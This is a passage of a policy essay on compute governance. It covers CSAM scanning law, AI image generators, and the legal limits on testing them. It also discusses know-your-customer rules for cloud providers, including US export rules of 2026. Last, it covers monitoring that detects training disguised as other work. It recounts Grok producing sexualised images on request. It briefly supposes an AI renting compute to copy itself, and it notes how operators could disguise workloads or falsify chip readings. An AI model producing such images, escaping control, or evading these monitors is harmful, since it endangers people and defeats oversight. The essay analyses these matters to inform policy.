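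These cases make it legally safer to require cloud providers to check who their customers are than to require them to inspect customers' data. A customer's name and payment details are part of the provider's own business records, and the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in 1974. Requiring providers to read a customer's code or training data would resemble the compulsory scanning that Congress has avoided.

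### Compulsory scanning in Britain and Europe

Britain, which has no equivalent of the Fourth Amendment, already requires some services to scan for CSAM. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced stricter measures, which it expects to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that the measures extend hash matching to more services, including pornography sites, and require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown CSAM. Services will also have to ban users who generate, upload or share the material and stop them from returning.

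After the consultation on these rules closed, Ofcom said that its measures did not recommend scanning private communications, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*. The British requirement therefore applies mainly to material that users make available to others. A customer's private files on a rented server would be much closer to the communications that Ofcom left out.

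The European Union has been more reluctant. Its Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order individual services to detect CSAM, including in private messages. Opponents called the plan "Chat Control" and argued that it would undermine encryption. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that dropped the compulsory orders and would let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

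### AI models that produce the images

AI developers can collect CSAM unintentionally because they gather billions of training images from the web. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel could not lawfully download the suspect images, so he relied on hash matching and had child protection organisations check the results. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and later released a cleaned version.

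Cleaning the data reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine them. Offenders also train published models further on abuse images, sometimes to reproduce the likeness of a particular child. The IWF found a web page with links to such models for 128 named victims.

The most widely reported failure involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Many of these would not meet the legal definition of CSAM. In January, xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers and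 then restricted it further.

British and European regulators opened investigations. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate because Grok was part of X, a social network covered by the Online Safety Act. A separate chatbot that did the same thing might have fallen outside Ofcom's powers. The British government promised in February to close this gap.

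The EU responded by banning the sale and use of AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual sexual images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban also covers services that lack sufficient protection against such misuse, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

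This is one of the closest existing laws to Russell's red lines because it bans a specific output and makes developers responsible for preventing it. But developers do not have to prove anything to an official before release, and the Commission is still consulting on guidelines for how the ban applies. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators.

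Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, possesses or supplies a program designed or adapted to create CSAM can go to prison for up to five years. That part of the Act did not come into force immediately. The offence is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse, and the government says it will not criminalise developers whose general-purpose models other people misuse.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

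The obvious way for a developer to check that its model cannot produce CSAM is to ask it for some, but if the model produces the material, the tester may have committed a serious crime. A minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from such testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). US federal law also bans producing and possessing the images.

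The conflict gets worse as the standard of proof rises. Under the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the model actually fails once in 500 attempts, 3,000 attempts will produce about six illegal images. The developer could stop after the first, but would already have that image on its computers.

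Testers have partial substitutes for directly measuring how often the complete system fails when someone attacks it. They can check whether the model refuses a request in its text reply, and block the image generator from running if it doesn't. They can also test separately whether the model can draw children and whether it can draw sexual scenes. A model that can do only one of these is less likely to combine them, so a developer might leave all pornography out of the training data.

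Britain's solution is to let the Home Secretary make regulations that give approved people a defence to the relevant offences while they test an AI system, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The regulations can attach conditions to each approval, make it a crime to break them, and impose fees. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the government can then authorise individual testers without another vote. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, and that they could examine models before release.

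The final Act includes this power, which permits testing without requiring it. A proof-of-safety requirement that covered CSAM would need a similar power, since developers could not otherwise gather the evidence lawfully. It would also have to specify who may keep the results and for how long, because a regulator checking a failed test would also have to possess the image. Tests involving nuclear secrets raise a related problem, which is also solved by approving particular people. Most tests for help with chemical or biological weapons don't raise this problem, because text that describes a dangerous procedure is rarely illegal to possess.

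### How far the comparison with cloud computing holds

CSAM screening mostly examines content. A service such as Gmail can find a matching file without knowing who its users are, and identity becomes important only after a match, when the police look for the person responsible. Under most proposals for compute screening, the provider would instead identify the customer first, and might never look at what the customer runs.

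CSAM is also illegal in itself. A few people, such as police officers and NCMEC's analysts, may handle the images, but no ordinary customer has a lawful reason to store them. The law is less clear on AI-generated images. Britain has treated realistic computer-made images like photographs since 1994, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. The US Supreme Court, however, struck down a ban on virtual child pornography in 2002 because it covered images that involved no real child. Even so, a reviewer can usually tell from the image alone whether it is illegal. By contrast, training a large AI model is legal almost everywhere, and the same computations might produce a tutor or a system that helps terrorists.

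Companies that make synthetic DNA offer a closer precedent, because members of the industry's main screening group check both the order and the customer. Their software compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and the company may ask what the customer is working on. A university laboratory that studies vaccines may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match alone does not determine whether the company fills the order.

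| | CSAM | Synthetic DNA | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider checks | Mainly files | The sequence and the customer | The customer and, in some proposals, the work |
| Reference list | Millions of known files | Known pathogens and toxins | None for dangerous training runs |
| Lawful uses of a flagged item | Almost none | Many, in research and medicine | Nearly all large training runs |
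| How a reviewer resolves doubt | By looking at the file | By asking about the customer's work | By asking about the customer's project |

DNA companies have an advantage over cloud providers because they must read a sequence to make it, while a cloud provider can run a customer's program without knowing what it does. But DNA screening, like CSAM screening, may miss new items that do not resemble anything on the list. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported using AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

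Hash matching could still help cloud providers with the narrow task of finding copies of AI models already known to be illegal or stolen. The British offence gives them a reason to act on a match. An internet company that unknowingly stores a customer's CSAM generator commits no offence, provided it removes the file promptly once it knows. A shared list of hashes for these models would work much like NCMEC's list of images. However, it would catch only exact copies, because training a model for a few more minutes would change its weights and therefore its hash.

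## Identifying the customers who rent computing power

Most proposals for compute screening start with the customers, because a cloud provider has no list of dangerous training runs to compare their work with. American officials and researchers have proposed several schemes for checking customers since 2023. The main current federal rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to identify customers linked to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

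### The steps of a customer check

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a threshold so that only customers who might be training a frontier model face the checks. They would set it in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already count for billing, without looking at the customer's data or code. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer would need about 28 million chip-hours at full speed to reach the 10^26 operations in SB 1047. The government would have to revise the threshold regularly as training methods improve.

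A customer could stay under the threshold by dividing a project among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government, and they ask for official guidance on what competitors may share without breaking antitrust law. Splitting a training run across data centres slows it down, because chips in different data centres exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building. But a developer could run successive stages of training with different providers, carrying the weights from one to the next, without losing much speed.

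Above the threshold, the provider asks for the customer's legal name, address, source of payment and owners. Ownership is the hardest of these to establish, and the provider has to check who controls the customer as well as who holds its shares. Suppose a Singapore company applies to rent 5,000 chips. A Hong Kong holding company owns 40 per cent of it, and a Shenzhen firm owns 60 per cent of the holding company. Multiplying the two gives the Shenzhen firm a 24 per cent stake, just under the 25 per cent at which American banks must identify an owner. But the Shenzhen firm controls the holding company, whose 40 per cent may be enough to control the customer if many small investors hold the rest.

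The provider then checks the answers against independent evidence, such as a company register, a passport or a bank's confirmation of the account. Next it assesses the risk. Under Egan and Heim's plan, the government would describe high-risk profiles, and providers would report any customer that matched one. A plausible profile is a company registered last month, with no staff or products, that wants to pay in advance for 10,000 chips. Providers would keep their records so that investigators could later find out who had trained a model. The government could also order a provider to refuse a customer. The plan leaves judgements about national security to officials, who have intelligence that a cloud company lacks.

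Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to rent computing power to run copies of itself. This would be harder if the provider confirmed that every large customer was a real legal entity.

### Screening as an alternative to a ban

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these rentals. They thought it would be hard to enforce, and that American cloud companies would lose business while China built up its own supply or found access elsewhere. They proposed barring only companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and only from renting large amounts of computing power.

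The main argument for screening customers is that a government can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter cannot take it back or decide how the buyer uses it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using and can shut off access at any time. But shutting off access works only during training, because a customer that has finished a model can download the weights and close its account. The provider therefore has to identify a dangerous customer before training ends.

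Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might eventually cover companies that train models on their own chips. These companies would have to keep the same records about themselves. The scheme would then include the largest developers, which a check on rentals misses, but no independent party would be checking them.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service to check their customers' identities. These companies rent out servers or chips on which customers run their own software. The proposal grew out of an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for an attack and disappearing before investigators could trace them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the effort to the training of large models.

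Each provider would have had to adopt a customer identification program, a written procedure for finding out whether a customer was foreign and, if so, verifying the customer's identity. The provider would have collected much the same details that SB 1047 later listed, such as payment sources and IP addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. The program would have had to state when the provider would refuse or close the account of a customer it could not verify. A provider could have sought an exemption by running an approved program to detect and deter abuse of its services.

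Many customers rent from resellers, which buy computing power from a large provider and sell it on. American providers would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent checks, and stop dealing with any that did not. Otherwise a customer who expected to fail the check could have rented the same servers through a reseller.

Separately, when a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to report the customer and details of the training run to the department within 15 days. Biden's order had provisionally defined such models by the same thresholds that SB 1047 later used. This reporting duty would not have applied to American customers.

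The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so they could have gone ahead, but the department appears not to have issued a final rule.

### Chip sales to China on condition of screening

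The first of the 2026 rules called for Chinese companies to do the screening. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed how it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

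An applicant must show that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. BIS also requires a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. Before shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the applicant claims.

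The laboratory test is a much stronger safeguard than the know-your-customer (KYC) condition. American officials can inspect chips before they leave, but they can do little to check how a data centre in China screens its customers afterwards. The list sent with an application describes the customers the company expects at that time, and the company may take on others later.

### The November rule and its threshold

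Chinese companies had meanwhile continued to rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as new data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China. The November rule is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this wording as evidence that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

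The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The countries include China, Russia and Iran, as well as Cambodia, Haiti and Nicaragua, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS decides on each application individually, so the sales are not banned, but the usual exceptions to export licensing do not apply.

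TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, because 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96. They would fit in 95 servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review's calculations.

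The cluster duties in SB 1047 began at 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. The November threshold is about 130 times lower. A customer at that threshold, with 758 H100s, would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide export limits, would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence. BIS stopped enforcing that plan in May 2025, and the November rule formally repealed it.

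Egan and Heim would have counted total operations, while the November rule's threshold is based on computing speed. A customer could therefore rent 700 H100s for a year without reaching the threshold, even though at full speed they could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Renting 2,000 H100s for a day would exceed the threshold, although they could perform less than a hundredth as many operations in that time.

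### What suppliers have to know

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law this includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier that chooses not to ask can still need a licence. Suppose that a server maker wants to ship 1,000 B200 chips to a data centre in Japan. It must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether the screening covers direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a listed country, and be able to give BIS the answers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping.

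This presumption puts a burden of proof on the supplier, much as a proof-of-safety requirement does on the developer. But the supplier has to establish where its customers come from, not that their models are safe.

A supplier that ships without a licence also has to warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need one. Whoever has the chips at that point must get the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that starts serving listed customers above the threshold needs a licence even if it played no part in the original export. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips do not move.

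### Customers' customers and linked data centres

A Chinese company could easily avoid a check on the direct customer by having a firm in another country rent the chips and train a model for it. The rule therefore extends to customers who train models for a company from a listed country, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to find out whom their customers serve. Because the rule covers providing models, a European company that rents chips in Japan and sells access to its chatbot could bring the data centre under the rule by signing up a large Chinese client.

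Operators also cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. The rule adds up the computing power a customer rents in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of two linked sites, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

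Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to add up the computing power of several listed companies that use the same data centre. Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would have 4.7 million TPP apiece but 14.2 million together. The text refers to access provided to "companies", which favours adding, and a cautious operator will do so. The total is also hard to measure. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers may share chips and that work may move between sites from one hour to the next.

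### Five countries, one exclusion and a deadline

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips. Recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or have an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, and the type, number and TPP of the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but other law firms' summaries of the rule do not mention this requirement.

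Section 744.24 has one exclusion, for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest existing products or content, as a shopping site or video app does. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese-owned video app can rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which clips to show, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS and the app uses the chips for nothing else. The limit on use is hard to enforce through identity checks, because the same company could use the same chips to train a chatbot overnight.

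Data centres that served listed companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application still pending on that date is not enough. The requirement covers anyone who provides a "significant" volume of computing power. The rule does not define "significant", but BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP. A data centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year or two. Chips already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

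### Where a customer comes from and what it does

BIS justifies the rule partly by citing the dangers that a proof-of-safety requirement addresses. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists these as faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. But the checks concern a company's headquarters and ownership. A data centre in Tokyo needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to an online tutoring company from Shanghai, but not to rent 50,000 to a Canadian company training a model on virology papers, unless that company works for somebody in a listed country.

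The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that section 744.24, as written, does not apply to computing power rented from an American facility, even by a Chinese company. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American providers, but it never became law.

| Scheme | Who would do the checking | Customers of concern | Status in December 2026 |
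|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Computing providers | Any large customer that matches a high-risk profile | Proposal |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of very large clusters | Anyone using enough computing power to train a covered model | Vetoed |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers, especially those training large models | Apparently never made final |
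| BIS rule of January 2026 | Chinese buyers of American chips | Unauthorised remote users | In force |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Companies linked to Macau or 22 embargoed countries | In force, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

The November rule would help officials find a Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia to avoid a proof-of-safety review, but not an American developer that rented them in Virginia. Extending the rule to every large customer would require a different threshold, because thousands of ordinary businesses may use 758 H100s or the equivalent. A limit close to the one in SB 1047 would leave only a few customers to check.

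### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Companies relied on this advice for years, and WilmerHale calls the November rule a significant exception to it.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November 2026. Critics can fairly ask why BIS needed the bill if it already had the power. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, nevertheless welcomed the rule, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

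BIS's best argument is that it is regulating hardware. The 2018 Act lets it control what happens to American chips after export, and the export regulations treat a change in how an item is used abroad as a transfer. That argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS can refuse to license a sale and so can presumably attach conditions to it. It is weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips in 2024 and has since changed only its customers. In that case the only new event is the service, which BIS said in 2009 it did not regulate. Since 2024 judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. However, Congress exempted export control decisions from most judicial review, so the question may reach a court only when the government tries to punish somebody.

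An older provision, section 744.23, requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in a listed country. BIS now says that this has covered remote customers since 2023 if they used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Under that reading, if a Chinese company rented 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s in 2024, exporting the chips without a licence was illegal. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves.

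Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable", and BIS's guidance gives companies some grounds for contesting them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said in May 2025 that supplying chips to providers that trained models for Chinese companies raised a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A company could reasonably have concluded from this that renting to an ordinary Chinese business was lawful. BIS could reply that the guidance dealt with a different rule and never approved such rentals. Companies must still choose between disclosing conduct they believed was legal and waiting to see whether the government prosecutes.

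### Cost, privacy and lost business

Providers object to the cost of customer checks. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $55,000 a day, so even a $20,000 background check would cost less than half a day's rent. The ongoing work is more expensive. A data centre has to track changes of ownership, find out whom its customers serve and measure computing power across its sites. Large cloud companies can spread these costs over many customers, while a small operator may turn away customers with complicated ownership structures.

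On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how much computing power each customer uses, so a threshold based on usage requires no new surveillance. They are right about the threshold, but the checks it triggers require new information about owners and, under the November rule, about customers' own clients. Some of this information may also go to a chip supplier that competes with the customer or has invested in its rivals. A better arrangement would let a data centre send confidential details directly to BIS, or to an independent auditor who would tell the supplier only whether the data centre had passed.

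A rule that binds only American providers is more likely to lose them business, because customers can move abroad. The November rule avoids much of this problem because it applies according to the chips a data centre uses. A data centre in Thailand or Norway has to comply if it uses Nvidia hardware, whoever owns the data centre. Customers can still avoid the rule by renting Chinese-made chips, and this gives Chinese manufacturers a larger market. How much that matters depends on how far those chips lag behind and how many of them China can make. If BIS approves a reasonable share of licence applications, such customers could stay on American systems, which is the alternative Egan and Heim propose.

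### Shell companies and the experience of banks

Anyone who expects to fail an identity check can set up a company that will pass. The November rule requires checks on indirect ownership and control, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructuring, but these checks work only if owners tell the truth or someone can catch them lying. Ownership records are often poor, and in March 2025 the United States exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their owners to the Treasury.

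For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. Under international standards, these firms were supposed to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more closely than those in rich countries such as the United States. A cloud provider that accepts a certificate of incorporation as proof of identity may therefore be relying on a firm that never checked who its client was.

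Banks also file many reports that police don't appear to follow up. A 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey found that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, police followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. The institute represents banks that want lighter rules, and its figure leaves out cases in which investigators searched the reports without contacting the bank. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that KYC reliably keeps criminals out, though they leave out the criminals it deterred, whom nobody can count.

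Screening compute customers is easier than screening bank customers in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. Suppose that 1,000 customers exceed a threshold, five of them are fronts, and the check flags 80 per cent of fronts and 5 per cent of honest customers. It will flag four fronts and about 50 honest companies. Only one flagged customer in 13 is a front, but a small team can investigate all 54 with site visits and interviews. A bank with ten million customers and the same rates would have to investigate more than half a million. A money launderer can also divide a large sum into thousands of small payments, but a developer who divides a cluster into small pieces makes training slower.

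The 80 per cent figure is the doubtful one. Banks mostly look for people who want to move money cheaply and quickly, but a government that wanted a frontier model could afford to fund a real company for several years, with engineers, an office and a working product. That company's documents would all be genuine.

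## Checking what rented computing power is used for

A front company with real engineers and genuine documents can pass an identity check. But if it claims to be building a shopping assistant and trains a frontier model instead, its cloud provider may be able to tell from how it uses the chips, without opening its files. The provider is much less likely to notice a customer who wants to develop a weapon, because that customer may need only a few chips for a few days.

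### What providers can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what providers already know about their customers' work. They read the privacy policies of large and small companies and conducted six interviews with commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most computation the customer could have done |
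| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| Measurements of each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Often | How much computation the customer did, and probably what kind |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, model weights | Usually not | What the model is for |

Customers can hardly falsify billing records. They can make the other measurements misleading by changing how a job behaves, but this will usually slow the job down.

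Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers would protect customers' models from theft. Their current security is good enough to stop opportunistic hackers but not a hostile government. As record keepers, they would store usage data. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

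Cloud providers could help enforce a proof-of-safety requirement by refusing to supply chips for a large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government or obtained any approval it needed. For developers that own their data centres, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

### Counting operations

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of how much computation each provider supplies to each customer. The provider would calculate

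FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The peak rate is the chip's top speed in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job actually achieves. Take a customer with 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the threshold in the November export rule, running at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak rate of 9.895 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so together they perform

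758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

They reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in SB 1047, takes a hundred times as long, or more than ten years. A customer that wanted to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s.

Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate. A provider that cannot measure it can assume a typical value, estimate it from power consumption, or assume 100 per cent, which gives an upper limit on the computing power used. That limit is enough to clear most customers, because they could not have reached the threshold even at full utilisation. A provider can also use the wrong peak rate. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a provider that assumed 16-bit numbers could undercount by half.

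A customer's total computation includes everything it ran. Training ten small models can use as much computation as training one large one, and a busy chatbot can use as much as a training run. A provider therefore needs some way to tell what kind of work its customer was doing.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform where providers would share usage data to catch customers who divide their work among several providers, modelled on how banks exchange signs of fraud. Each provider would report its large customers' total usage, and the operator would add up the totals. A government body would be a better operator than the providers themselves, since rivals would otherwise learn who one another's customers were. Heim and colleagues want a technical system that would let providers compare records without exposing the details.

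The totals would depend on accurate identity checks, because two companies with the same hidden owner would otherwise look like separate customers. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, providers would report twice a year, so a 90-day training run could finish before anyone saw the total. To stop a run rather than trace it afterwards, the government would need reports every week or two.

### Telling training from other work

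Large training runs are recognisable because thousands of chips work steadily for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In inference, chips run a finished model to answer requests, which arrive unevenly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the maximum rated power unused, while inference left about 21 per cent. Training left less because its chips reached their peaks together.

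Software can learn to recognise such differences. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a public collection of records from a computing cluster, including the chips' activity, memory use and temperature. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this collection were 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They doubt that the figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an honest company to a regulator.

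In April 2026, Ansari found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. Researchers have since begun to fill both gaps.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a set of 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else, and a detector that uses readings chips can supply without slowing down. An earlier system identified inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its measurements added at least 1,200 per cent in overhead, which no commercial customer would accept.

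An operator could falsify a chip's own readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used an external probe to measure the electricity going into a single H200 chip. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a detector that had not been trained on that disguise still identified training at least 99 per cent of the time.

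These are the best results so far, but they come from one chip in a controlled experiment. A chip that serves a model all day produces 17,280 five-second windows, so a 3 per cent error rate would mean more than 500 errors a day. A provider could average over many windows, but this does not help when the classifier misclassifies the same kind of work every time.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found an extreme case of this. A detector published by Gargiulo and Kulp, trained to resist disguises, caught all three test runs that hid training alongside declared work. But it also classified as training every sample of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The result shows how badly a classifier can fail on unfamiliar honest work, though not that this detector is worse than other methods, because the test conditions differed from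 those it was built for.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* starts instead from what the customer says it will run. The checker records that work, learns its electrical signature and flags anything that doesn't match. This requires no examples of training runs, but customers must declare their work and keep the declaration up to date. Heim and colleagues would also combine declarations with automatic checks, and have staff follow up when the classifier is unsure.

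Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a determined government could probably make it difficult to classify computing work by its power consumption. They found it more promising to restrict what the chips can do. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another at high speed but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. A long chatbot answer is a few kilobytes, while the updates exchanged in one step of training a 70-billion-parameter model can total 140 gigabytes. The slow connection would let the answers through but make it impractical for the group to join a larger training run.

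### Why chip activity reveals little about weapons

None of these methods can identify the subject of the work, because chips perform the same kind of multiplications whether a model is learning about crop diseases or human diseases, and whether a user is asking for help with a vaccine or a weapon.

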